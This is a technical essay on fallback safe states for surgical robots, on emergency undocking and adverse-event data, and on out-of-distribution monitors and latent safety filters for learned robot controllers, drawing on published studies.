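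New rules in California require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. In December 2025, one caller waited 53 minutes. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A car waiting five minutes for an assistant's answer cannot obey such an order in time unless the company can move it to the front of the queue.

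## Choosing a safe state for a surgical robot

A stopped surgical robot, unlike a stopped robotaxi, has staff beside it who can help at once, but its instrument may still be holding, piercing or cutting something. Its designers must decide what the arm, the jaws and any powered tool should each do when the controller fails.

### Seven candidate safe states

The simplest option is to freeze the arm with its brakes on. This needs no sensors and, if springs apply the brakes, no power. It suits a milling tool in bone, because the staff have fixed the limb in place and the bone does not stretch or slide around the tool. But freezing can injure a patient who has a needle halfway through soft tissue. Suppose the tissue moves 10 mm with each breath and pulls on the needle with 0.3 N per millimetre (invented figures). Each breath then pulls the tissue against the frozen needle with a force of up to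 3 N, and at 12 breaths a minute this happens 60 times in five minutes.

Braking itself can also go wrong. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes experiments that injected faults into RAVEN II, a research robot. Corrupted messages made the control software treat the robot as being in emergency stop while the safety controller was still starting up. The two then switched back and forth between states, and the left and right arms lost synchronisation. Other faults caused repeated braking, sudden jumps of the arms and broken cables.

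A second option is to keep the motors on and hold either a position or a force. Holding a force is right for a clamped vessel, because the jaws can adjust to keep the vessel shut as its wall thins or shifts. Holding a force is dangerous when the instrument is pushing a needle. If the tissue gives way, the controller advances the needle to restore the force and drives it into whatever lies behind the tissue.

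An instrument held in position under power can also move. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) recorded 46 times when the surgeon disengaged the right-hand control to reposition the hand during an operation on a pig. The instrument usually moved by about 0.1 mm, but four times it moved between 2.6 and 17.8 mm. The surgeon's hand moved by a median of 56.5 mm while the control was disengaged, so the system has to reset its reference point before it reconnects the hand and instrument, or the instrument could jump.

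Third, the arm can go limp so that staff can move it by hand. This is useful when an arm is in the way of a resuscitation and its instrument is already out of the body. It is harmful if the arm is holding the liver up and away from the surgical site, because the liver drops back, possibly onto a blade. As *Physical AI* warns, cutting power may release a load or destabilise the robot, so designers need a hazard analysis for each system.

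Shutting off power to the tool is a separate decision from stopping the arm. When the tool is milling bone, the robot should normally shut off the power first, because a cutter that keeps spinning in a stationary arm heats the bone around it. But if an electrosurgical instrument is halfway through sealing an artery, shutting off the current leaves a weak seal that may burst when the jaws open.

Opening a grasper's jaws helps when the grasper is pulling on the bowel and the arm can no longer follow the bowel's movement, but it causes bleeding if the jaws are clamping a vessel.

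The robot can also withdraw the instrument along its entry path. If a guidewire has lodged in a small side branch of an artery, pulling it back into the main vessel may be enough. But if the wire has pierced the artery wall, it may be partly plugging the hole, and withdrawing it would let blood out.

The last option is to hand control to the surgeon. This is usually right for a half-placed needle, which somebody has to rotate along its curve to remove cleanly. It fails when the surgeon cannot respond in time. A milling tool 3 mm from a nerve and advancing towards it at 1 mm a second will reach it in three seconds. If the surgeon needs five seconds to look up, understand the alarm and take the controls, the tool will already be 2 mm into the nerve. *Physical AI* therefore requires a bound on the handover delay, and a safe waiting behaviour whenever the delay is longer than the time left. In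 this example, the robot should stop the cutter and the arm before calling the surgeon.

Most real fallbacks combine several safe states. A robot with two instruments may need to hold a vessel with one while it switches off the other. An emergency stop that treats every joint and tool alike will therefore be wrong for some part of many operations.

### What IEC 80601-2-77 requires

The first international safety standard specifically for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, appeared in 2019. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) explains the standard based on its draft. Chinzei led the project that wrote it. The standard uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" instead of "surgical robot", partly to stress that the machine assists surgeons and does not replace them.

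Its central concept is *essential performance*, the performance a device needs to be safe. Chinzei gives two requirements. The first, integrity of information, is that no unacceptable risk arises if information essential to the surgery degrades, such as the picture from the endoscope (the camera inside the body). The second, integrity of motion control, is that no unacceptable risk arises if the robot controls the instrument less well than it should.

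In the pig operation, the robot stalled for 3.7 minutes. The console kept sending the surgeon's commands, with no gap longer than 20 milliseconds, but neither instrument tip moved. Whether this loss of motion control breached the second requirement would depend on what the tips were holding.

Both requirements allow performance to degrade as long as the resulting risk stays acceptable, so they are closer to the definition of a safe state than to that of a minimal risk condition. They also let the manufacturer choose the state. A frozen arm or a limp arm could comply if the risk analysis for that robot and procedure supports it.

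For robots that a surgeon steers throughout, such as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, Chinzei makes the operator responsible for continuously monitoring the movement and requires the equipment to stop quickly when the operator asks. A surgeon watching the endoscope picture can't also watch the arms outside the body, so the standard lets an assistant or nurse monitor them. This arrangement depends on people noticing and reacting, and it gets weaker as the robot does more by itself, because a surgeon who is only supervising has to recognise a bad movement that somebody else's program planned.

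IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), a revision still under way, is a committee draft for vote, so national bodies can still comment on it. It covers the robot, the wider system around it and the conditions under which they interact with other equipment, but excludes radiotherapy. Where another specific standard applies, manufacturers have to meet both. Electrosurgical generators, for example, have their own standard, IEC 60601-2-2. A fallback that freezes the arm and cuts the current therefore falls under two standards and often involves two manufacturers, and somebody has to check that the two actions happen in the right order.

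### Recoverable and non-recoverable faults

Commercial robots classify their own faults as recoverable or non-recoverable. Xu and Qin (2016) describe the usual scheme in *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)*. In a recoverable fault, a light on the arm turns yellow and an alarm sounds. The staff follow the on-screen instructions to clear the fault, then carry on. In a non-recoverable fault, the light turns red. The staff write down the error number for the manufacturer and restart the system, which sometimes solves the problem. If repeated restarts fail, they remove the robot and finish the operation by laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) or open surgery.

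"Non-recoverable" therefore means that the robot cannot clear the fault while running, and is a poor guide to the danger to the patient. A red fault between two steps may only delay the operation, whereas a yellow one may freeze an arm that is holding a bleeding vessel. Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026), in *When seconds matter*, use "recoverable" and "non-recoverable" more broadly. They class a minor bleed as a recoverable error, and both cardiac arrest and robot failures that force the team to convert to another technique as non-recoverable errors. A hospital that uses both definitions should make sure its staff know which one is meant when somebody calls out "non-recoverable".

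*Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* reports 12 yellow and 5 red errors in 132 prostate operations with Medtronic's Hugo robot. Of the ten yellow errors with a reported remedy, eight were resolved by removing the instrument, and two required staff to remove and replace the arm and its port. One operation needed a full system restart and lasted 374 minutes in total. Eight of the 17 errors occurred in the first nine operations, so an experienced team's error rate is probably lower than the average.

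Sometimes the surgical team continues with less equipment, as a fail-degraded design would. *Utility guideline and considerations for the novel Hugo™ RAS (robotic-assisted surgery) system* reports two bowel operations in which the robot failed to recognise one of its arms at power-up. A restart fixed the problem in one operation, and in the other the surgeon used three robotic arms.

The robot's error messages may also be hard to interpret. *A roadmap for robotic-assisted sigmoid resection in diverticular disease* describes a bowel operation with another robot, the Senhance, which displayed "limited motion" and "exceeding force" although the staff could find no collision or overextended arm. They converted to laparoscopy, and technicians later found a damaged arm. Converting was the right response even though the messages had pointed to the wrong problem.

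After a successful restart, the surgical team must still decide whether to continue with the robot. A Brazilian nurse quoted in *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* recalled that the system restarted after a power failure, but the surgeon converted to open surgery because the robot might be unstable. The robot had recovered by its manufacturer's definition, but nobody in the room could show that the cause of the failure was gone.

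Malfunctions are more common than conversions. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports ten robot malfunctions (3.4%) and three conversions (1%) in 295 operations with the Senhance system, and attributes most conversions to difficult anatomy.

### Emergency undocking

When the robot cannot continue, or the patient's heart stops, the staff have to *undock* the robot by taking the instruments out, detaching the arms from the ports in the patient's body and moving the robot away. The speed of this manual part of the fallback depends heavily on practice. Büdeyri and colleagues describe a hospital protocol by Shah and colleagues in which only the console surgeon or the lead anaesthetist may call "Emergency undock", and everyone else then has a fixed task. Repeated drills with a real robot and a mannequin cut the time from 3 minutes to 40 seconds. If a patient were losing 300 ml of blood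 a minute, that would reduce the loss during undocking from 900 ml to 200 ml, out of the roughly five litres in an adult's body.

For *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (2026), Hübler, Hensel and colleagues filmed six teams through three rounds of a simulated cardiac arrest to find out where time was lost. The average time to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 seconds in the third, which came months later and without warning. Undocking took about 30 seconds in every round, but the teams started it after 7 seconds instead of 18 and began compressions sooner once it was done. Between the first and third rounds, the share of teams that announced the emergency properly rose from a third to 83%, and the share that turned on the lights rose from a third to 100%.

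The robot's design also affects how long undocking takes. Teams undocked the da Vinci in 21 seconds on average and the Hugo in 41, but they started compressions about equally soon with both. In five of the nine Hugo runs, somebody began compressions while up to two arms were still attached to their ports, although all the instruments were already out. Hübler and colleagues decided against making this the rule because a team under stress might start while an instrument was still inside the patient.

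These figures are close to a best case. The same staff had needed 4.0 minutes for the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes for the Hugo when they undocked from real patients without an emergency. A mannequin also has no vessels that can bleed when the gripper lets go. Converting to open surgery takes longer than undocking, though practice helps with that too. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* summarises a study by Zattoni and colleagues in which 20 simulations cut the time to open conversion by 55%. Most of the errors came from doing tasks in the wrong order.

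For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) surveyed 52 theatre staff from ten countries about the right order of steps. Over several rounds of anonymous voting, at least 80% of those voting agreed with each of 37 statements. All 40 people who voted on the statement about bleeding agreed that an arm controlling a bleed should stay in place until a hand-held instrument or direct access has taken over. All 40 also wanted the tools for releasing an instrument by hand within immediate reach. Without these tools, staff have no good way to remove an instrument if the robot loses power while the instrument's jaws are shut.

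The statement with the least support was that the surgeon should stop operating as soon as the team decides to undock, whether or not the bleeding is under control. Of the 41 who voted, 34 agreed. The dissenters have a reasonable case, since a surgeon who is seconds from closing a vessel may do more good by finishing than by letting go of the controls. But staff who are detaching the arms need to know that the arms won't move. The requirement to keep the bleeding-control arm in place partly addresses the objection, but only when an arm is already holding the vessel.

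The panel agreed that instruments should come out at once in the worst emergencies, when nobody can control the bleeding or the heart is failing. Ryan and colleagues arranged the statements into a sequence but did not ask the panel to assess it. The result is based on what experienced staff believe, and nobody has yet shown that it improves outcomes. Only 54% of the panel worked in a unit with a formal undocking protocol, although two thirds had been through at least one emergency undocking.

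### What adverse-event reports can show

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of surgical robot failures, though it is now old. It analysed 10,624 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2000 and 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient in 14.7% of reports, instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%, and the camera or display failed in 2.6%.

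The team restarted the system in 3.1% of the reported events, converted to another technique in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. The 7.3% is a share of reports, not of all operations, and corresponds to about 780 conversions in some 1.75 million operations, or one in 2,200. In studies by individual hospitals, which Alemzadeh and colleagues also collected, equipment failures forced a conversion in 0.9% of operations on average, about twenty times as often. Hospitals with many failures may have been more inclined to publish, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most conversions were never reported to the FDA.

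The database has other limitations. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and nearly half did not identify the type of surgery. Reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while operations rose tenfold. Robots may have become less reliable, or people may have become more willing to report problems. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

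Newer work has not replaced the study. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still take their malfunction rates from it. One of their tables gives the 7.3% as a share of the 1,104 interrupted operations, which would mean only about 80 conversions. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 FDA reports from 2013 to 2023, 46% of which involved harm to the patient. These reports must be a selection, because the earlier study counted 4,124 malfunction reports in 2013 alone. The researchers labelled the selected reports to train a classifier and did not give a rate.

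More recent counts exist for orthopaedic robots. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* found 521 FDA reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. The surgeon converted to the manual technique in 71 of them, and there was a delay in 146, averaging 18 minutes. The most common hardware failure was a broken impaction handle or platform, which no software fallback would have prevented. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) found 140 reports between July 2012 and December 2025, including 46 for the ROSA robot and 45 for the MAKO. Ranking the two robots would also require the number of operations each performed.

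These counts classify failures by outcome and broken part. They mainly lack the information a designer would need to choose between freezing and releasing, which is what the instrument was holding when it failed, what state the robot went into, and whether that state made things worse. One case in Keenan and colleagues' review, which ended in a $700,000 settlement, shows why the robot's state matters, because an arm moved spontaneously and cut a patient's liver.

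### Automatic withdrawal of a guidewire

*Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that chooses one of these states by itself. It steers a guidewire and catheter through the veins of the head, towards a place where doctors can implant electrodes without opening the skull. When a learned model predicts that the attempt will fail, the robot pulls the wire back.

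Task A covers the route from the jugular vein in the neck to the near end of a large vein along the top of the brain, and task B continues along that vein. Robertshaw and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error in simulation, on stretched and twisted versions of one patient's veins, and kept a second patient's veins for testing. The controller receives the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, its own last action and the target. It doesn't receive the X-ray image or the shape of the vessel, so it has no direct information about how close the wire is to the vessel wall.

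The predictor is a separate network that estimates the probability of failure within the next 20 control steps, or about 2.7 seconds in simulation. It displays a warning when the estimate exceeds 50%. If the estimate stays above 80% for six steps in a row, the robot withdraws the wire at full commanded speed for ten steps. This would withdraw about 5 cm of wire at the simulation's speed and control rate, though the physical robot moved more slowly.

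| Veins and task | Simulated successes | Physical successes | Simulated failures detected | False alarms in successful simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training veins, task A | 214 of 250 | 4 of 5 | 36 of 36 | 2.3% |
| Training veins, task B | 246 of 250 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.8% |
| New veins, task A | 105 of 250 | 2 of 5 | 144 of 145 | 6.7% |
| New veins, task B | 229 of 250 | 4 of 5 | 21 of 21 | 0.9% |

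In simulation, the predictor missed one failure in 206 and typically gave its first warning about three seconds before the failure. It performed much worse in the physical tests, which used rigid 3D-printed models of the veins under a real X-ray machine. The estimated risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. In task A, the average estimate exceeded 50% for much of the later part of successful runs.

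Robertshaw and colleagues attribute this to differences in motion, timing or tracking between the simulation and the physical set-up. Timing may matter more than it seems, because one of the predictor's inputs is how far the run has progressed. Successful simulated runs lasted only 10 to 13 seconds on average, against a limit of about 60 seconds. If that input measures elapsed time, and most simulated failures were runs that reached the limit, the predictor could have scored well largely by tracking elapsed time. It would then raise false alarms on the slower physical robot, where successful runs took one and a half to three minutes on average. Repeating the simulation with varied time limits would test this.

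Robertshaw and colleagues say they have not shown automatic withdrawal to be safe or beneficial. They ran no matched trials without it, so nobody can tell whether it rescued any run. Withdrawal could prolong the procedure, scrape the wire repeatedly against the vessel wall, or interrupt a run that would have recovered on its own. The experiments counted a run as successful if the tip reached its target, and did not measure contact force, stress on the wall or perforation. The plastic veins did not stretch or pulse. They trained the predictor on one controller's failures in simulation, so it may not recognise a tracking error or a broken motor.

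The physical failures suggest that withdrawing the wire would sometimes be the right response. In one, the wire entered the opposite jugular vein, and in two others it lodged in a small branch. But friction was a major cause of failure, and a wire that sticks during insertion may also be hard to withdraw. Robertshaw and colleagues want a person to arm and supervise the function until someone measures those forces.

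### Fallbacks in robots that operate by themselves

Autonomous surgery on soft tissue is still mostly research. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), robots have performed selected steps, such as stitching bowel and clipping or cutting vessels, but have autonomously removed a three-dimensional, tumour-like mass in only three studies. Autonomous bone surgery is further along. Chinzei describes ROBODOC, a commercial system that mills bone along a path computed from scans. The operator approves the path and then watches that the system follows it. The fallback is therefore an attentive operator with a stop control, and stopping is reasonable because bone is rigid. For knee replacement, *ArthroCut* (2026) proposes a learned system that cuts bone in small movements that software can verify. Verification can keep a bad movement from starting, but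 if the system fails mid-cut, it still needs one of the seven states.

*ArthroCut* also summarises the best-known soft-tissue work, in which the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched bowel in live pigs under supervision and could recover from disturbances during the task. Such recovery lets the robot continue the task but does not by itself provide a safe state.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of a fallback, in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They trained a controller on recordings of surgeons removing the appendix from live rabbits. The controller then operated on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and a live electrosurgical instrument, and completed the operation in three of them.

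The learned controller had several independent safeguards. The surgeon could take over at any moment. A separate program stopped an arm that approached the limits of its joints. Another limit would have aborted the run if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it entered the body, since that stretches the abdominal wall. Current to the tissue stayed off unless the controller's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's own interlock allowed it.

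In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm in an awkward joint position. The joint-limit program stopped the arm before the learned controller could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. The fallback worked, but this was an easy case because the controller had not yet touched tissue, and no run had to stop with the appendix half cut.

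Under the learned controller, the instrument shafts never moved more than 0.84 mm from the entry point. Every reading beyond the 5 mm limit that day came while a person was steering the robot. Handing control to the surgeon can therefore lead to breaches that did not occur under the learned controller. Designers have to decide whether the limit should still apply after a handover, when enforcing it could interrupt the surgeon's attempt to rescue the patient.

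Other recent systems rely on simpler rules. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in pigs with a surgeon-controlled humanoid robot. The team fixed its reasons for converting in advance: an unstable animal, too poor a view or too little room to continue safely, or a technical limit of the robot. It never had to convert, though it paused five times for more than three minutes each to recalibrate or reposition the robot. In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a humanoid that fetches and hands over instruments in a simulated operating theatre. Abnormal forces or joint movements trigger an emergency stop that stays on until somebody outside the system releases it. This suits a robot carrying a tray, which can stand still indefinitely, but applying the same rule unchanged to an arm inside a patient would recreate the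 problem of the frozen needle.

An autonomous surgical robot would ideally choose its safe state based on the current step of the operation. While Yee and colleagues' robot is approaching the appendix, it could open its jaws and withdraw with little risk. During the cut, one instrument is holding the appendix under tension and the other has burned through part of it, so the grasper should keep holding while the current is switched off. Yee and colleagues trained a program to recognise from video which of four phases the operation was in. In live animals, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, so the surgeon had to indicate each phase by pressing a key.

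## Detecting that the system no longer knows its own state

A bad state estimate can cause errors in the fallback as well as the normal controller, and it is harder to detect than a broken part. A failed lidar stops sending data, but a vision program given an image full of smoke still outputs a position in the usual format.

### How a learned estimate goes wrong

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates two numbers from each image: the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. The steering command depends only on the sum 0.74p + 0.44θ, and the aircraft turns until that sum is zero. If the network's estimate of p is always 3 m too high or too low,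 the aircraft settles 3 m to one side of the centreline while its estimate of p is zero. If the error is 10 m, the estimate is still zero when the aircraft has left the runway.

Engineers train such a network by adjusting its weights until its average error on a set of labelled images is small. A small training error does not limit the error on images of a different kind. If f is the trained network and g is any function that equals zero on every training image, then f and f + 1000g have the same training error but can differ by any amount on other images.

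On one simulated runway, the network mistook a marking along the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, when the marking was too dark to see, the aircraft taxied correctly from the same starting point. From another starting point, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but ran off it at night because darkness hid the centreline. A simple rule such as "distrust the camera at night" would have made the outcome from the first starting point worse.

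Estimates from point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that a lidar or depth camera measures, have the same weakness. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical system in which one network marks the pixels that show tissue, a depth camera turns those pixels into points, and a second network computes the robot's next movement from the points. If the first network includes part of an instrument by mistake, the second network receives a shape that no piece of tissue has.

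### Why a density over raw pixels fails

Training a density model and raising an alarm when a new input gets a low score works for a single quantity such as speed, but not for whole camera images.

Suppose a model learns from clear images of 10,000 pixels, and the brightness of each pixel follows its own independent bell curve. Let z be a pixel's distance from its average brightness, in standard deviations. The logarithm of an image's density is then a constant minus half the sum of z² over all the pixels. In clear images z² averages 1, so the sum is close to 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. Fog that halves the contrast also halves every z, which reduces the sum to about 2,500 and raises the logarithm of the density by about 3,750. The model therefore assigns a far higher density to the foggy image than to the clear images it learned from.

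Pixels in real images are not independent, but trained generative models can make the same mistake. In one study, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood (the probability density a model assigns to an image) to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

An alarm for unusually high scores as well as low ones would detect the fog. It could still miss an image with too little contrast in one half and too much in the other, because the two effects can cancel out. Small objects also change the total too little to stand out. If a person's legs cover 50 of the 10,000 pixels, and each of those pixels is two standard deviations from its average, the sum rises by about 150, which is hardly more than its normal variation.

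Comparing a new image with stored ones has a related problem, because differences average out over many dimensions and leave random points at nearly equal distances from one another. The standard deviation of these distances is about half the mean in two dimensions, but about 0.7% of the mean in 10,000. The nearest of 1,000 stored images is then only about 2% closer than the average one. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to vary together, which weakens the effect, but pixel distance remains a poor measure of whether two scenes are alike.

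### What monitors measure instead

Most monitors first use a trained network to reduce the image to *features*, a shorter list of numbers that depends more on what is in the scene than on individual pixels. Density models can work better on features than on raw pixels, especially when there are only a few features.

Another common signal is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks give similar answers where the training data constrained them but may differ elsewhere. A monitor can also use *reconstruction error*. One network compresses the image, another rebuilds it, and a poor copy suggests unfamiliar content. This can miss an unfamiliar object that is easy to rebuild. *Prediction error* is the difference between the sensor readings a model predicted and the actual readings, so a monitor can measure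 it only after at least one step of real movement.

None of these signals measures danger directly. The taxiing study found that a large estimation error sometimes did no harm because the controller corrected it later, while a small one could grow until the aircraft left the runway. An ensemble of five networks did not solve this, because in some positions all five agreed on a wrong answer, and in others they disagreed although the aircraft was safe.

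### Setting the alarm threshold

*Conformal calibration* turns any of these scores into an alarm with a proven error rate. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 runs in which the system failed. For each run, they take the highest score it reached while a fallback could still have helped, then rank the 99 scores from highest to lowest. The 95th score is the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score reaches it.

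If a new failing run comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the runs are ranked from highest to lowest score. The monitor misses the new run only if it ranks in the last five places, below the 95th recorded score, so the chance of a miss is 5%. With n recorded failing runs and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, a 5% miss rate needs at least 19 failing runs, a 1% rate needs 99 and a 0.1% rate needs 999.

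The proof works for any score, even one unrelated to failure. Such a score would still catch 95% of failing runs, but it would also raise an alarm in about 95% of successful ones. The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. About one in 20 sets of 99 runs gives a threshold that misses more than 9% of failing runs.

Failures are hard to record, particularly in surgery, so many teams calibrate the detector on successful runs. With 99 such runs, for example, they take the detector's peak score from each, rank the scores from lowest to highest, and raise an alarm when a new score exceeds the 95th. This limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs but doesn't limit missed failures, because a failure may score no higher than a normal run.

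The calculation has to count whole runs because the frames within a run resemble one another. Ninety-nine one-minute runs at ten frames a second contain 59,400 frames, but if only one run took place in fog, the engineers have one example of fog, not 600. Error rates per frame also do not determine error rates per run. If a monitor misses 5% of dangerous frames and the misses are scattered, it may catch every failure a fraction of a second late. If the misses are concentrated in a few runs, one failing run in 20 may have no alarm. A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame means an average of 30 false alarms in a one-minute run.

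The proof also requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new run could equally well have been any of the recorded ones. A new kind of failure with low scores may fall in the last five places half the time, so the 5% bound no longer holds. Installing the monitor can also break the condition, because the fallback takes the machine into situations that no recorded run contained.

### Switching a taxiing aircraft to GPS

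Chakraborty and colleagues used a calibrated threshold to trigger a fallback for their aircraft. They used *reachability analysis* to work backwards from the edge of the runway and compute the starting states from which the normal controller would take the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. They labelled images from those states as dangerous and trained a second network to recognise them, using 240,000 images from three airports in the morning and at night.

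The monitor's threshold was set to catch 99.5% of dangerous images. The calibration used single images, so the bound applies to individual images, not whole runs. The monitor was then tested in the evening, a time of day missing from the training data, at the same three airports and two new ones, Newark and San Francisco. At Newark in clear weather, it caught 98.1% of dangerous images, so its miss rate was almost four times the target. At San Francisco, it caught 99.9% but raised many false alarms, classifying only about 70% of all images correctly. Recalibrating with some images from the new conditions brought the average detection rate back to 99.5%, but Newark in clear weather still reached only 98.7%, and false alarms became more common.

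In one version of the fallback, the controller responds to a flagged image by taking its position and heading from GPS instead of the camera. This greatly reduced the number of starting states that led the aircraft off the runway. The test favoured GPS, however, because Chakraborty and colleagues simulated it as the true state plus random noise, which averages out over time. A real receiver can be off by the same few metres for minutes.

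The second version needs no other source of position. Each flagged image lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s, until the images look safe again or the aircraft stops. A slower aircraft covers less ground while it turns, so it has more room to correct its course. The share of starting states that led the aircraft off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%.

More than half of the failures remained. Some begin so close to the edge that the aircraft has no room to turn. The aircraft also brakes very gently. At 25 images a second, it slows by 0.25 m/s each second, so a full stop takes 20 seconds and 50 metres. An alarm helps only if the aircraft can still recover when the alarm is raised, and planning methods such as Fallback-Safe MPC try to ensure in advance that it can.

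### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Three equations describe the motion of an aircraft on a runway, but nobody can write down equations for every way in which a stack of blocks might topple. A *latent safety filter* uses a *world model* instead. This is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the *latent*, and predicts how each action will change that list. The filter gives every latent z a safety value

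V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where l(z) is negative if z is a failure and z′ is the latent that the model predicts after the action. A negative V means that the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. Before each action, the filter computes V for the predicted result. If V is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest V.

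Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that world models can predict safe outcomes for dangerous actions in unfamiliar scenes. They trained one on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. When they made it predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped out to a safe position, so a safety filter that relies on this prediction would approve the drive.

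Checking whether the predicted latent state looks familiar does not help, because the model has replaced the unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter detected only 56% of unsafe states using a density score on the latent state alone, compared with 87% using a density score on the latent state and action together, and 95% using an ensemble's disagreement about the action's effect.

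Seo and colleagues therefore treat high disagreement as a kind of failure, so the fallback policy steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with theirs. Timeouts rose from 1% to 8% of attempts. They calibrated the disagreement threshold on familiar runs, so it limits false alarms but not missed detections.

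Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble does not reveal an error they all share. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained the world model at normal speed, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the same motion, so they made the same wrong prediction, and the disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

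Their own filter compares the model's predicted latent with the one computed from the next camera image. Recent differences set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V it can find in that region. When predictions are accurate, the region is small and the filter behaves almost normally. As errors grow, it intervenes earlier.

At every step, the radius tends to grow if the latest error was larger than it, and otherwise it can shrink. This keeps the long-run share of errors outside the radius near a chosen level, even if conditions change. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the target is 20%, and after T steps the actual share is within 17/T of it. Their physical robot takes 15 steps a second, so that margin takes nearly two minutes to fall to one percentage point, and many failures end well before then. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius so that the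 filter does not react to impossible states, and with the cap the guarantee again requires exchangeability.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters in 480 runs on a physical arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When images reached the world model ten frames late, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing throws as theirs. When the tomato jerked out of the pan, a competing filter that used an ensemble also did well. In a simulated task with altered timing, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it classified so many situations as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter stalled less, but it can respond only after it detects an error, so it cannot prevent a failure caused by the first bad prediction.

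### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A safety filter can avoid failures by refusing most actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, traced part of this over-refusal to information missing from the world model's latent state. In their simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal in the presence of a randomly placed block, and the ball brakes whenever the filter refuses a push. If the latent state does not record the block, the filter receives the same input whether or not the block is in the way, so it must accept the push in both cases or refuse it in both.

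To measure this, they grouped similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. To stop every dangerous action in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least that share of safe actions.

One study compared three latents: the planner's own, one trained jointly for planning and safety, and one from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each latent had its own filter, which could also make distinctions within a cell and was calibrated on dangerous actions to accept at most 2% of them.

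| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted | Block collisions accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Trained for both | 0.94–0.96 | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the one using the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block. Its average stayed near the target because most dangerous pushes would have hit a wall, which the filter could predict from the ball's position and speed. A filter can therefore meet a conformal bound overall and still be weak against one kind of hazard. Cao and Bansal's error check would probably not reveal this weakness before a collision, because the block would be missing from both the predicted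 latent and the observed one.

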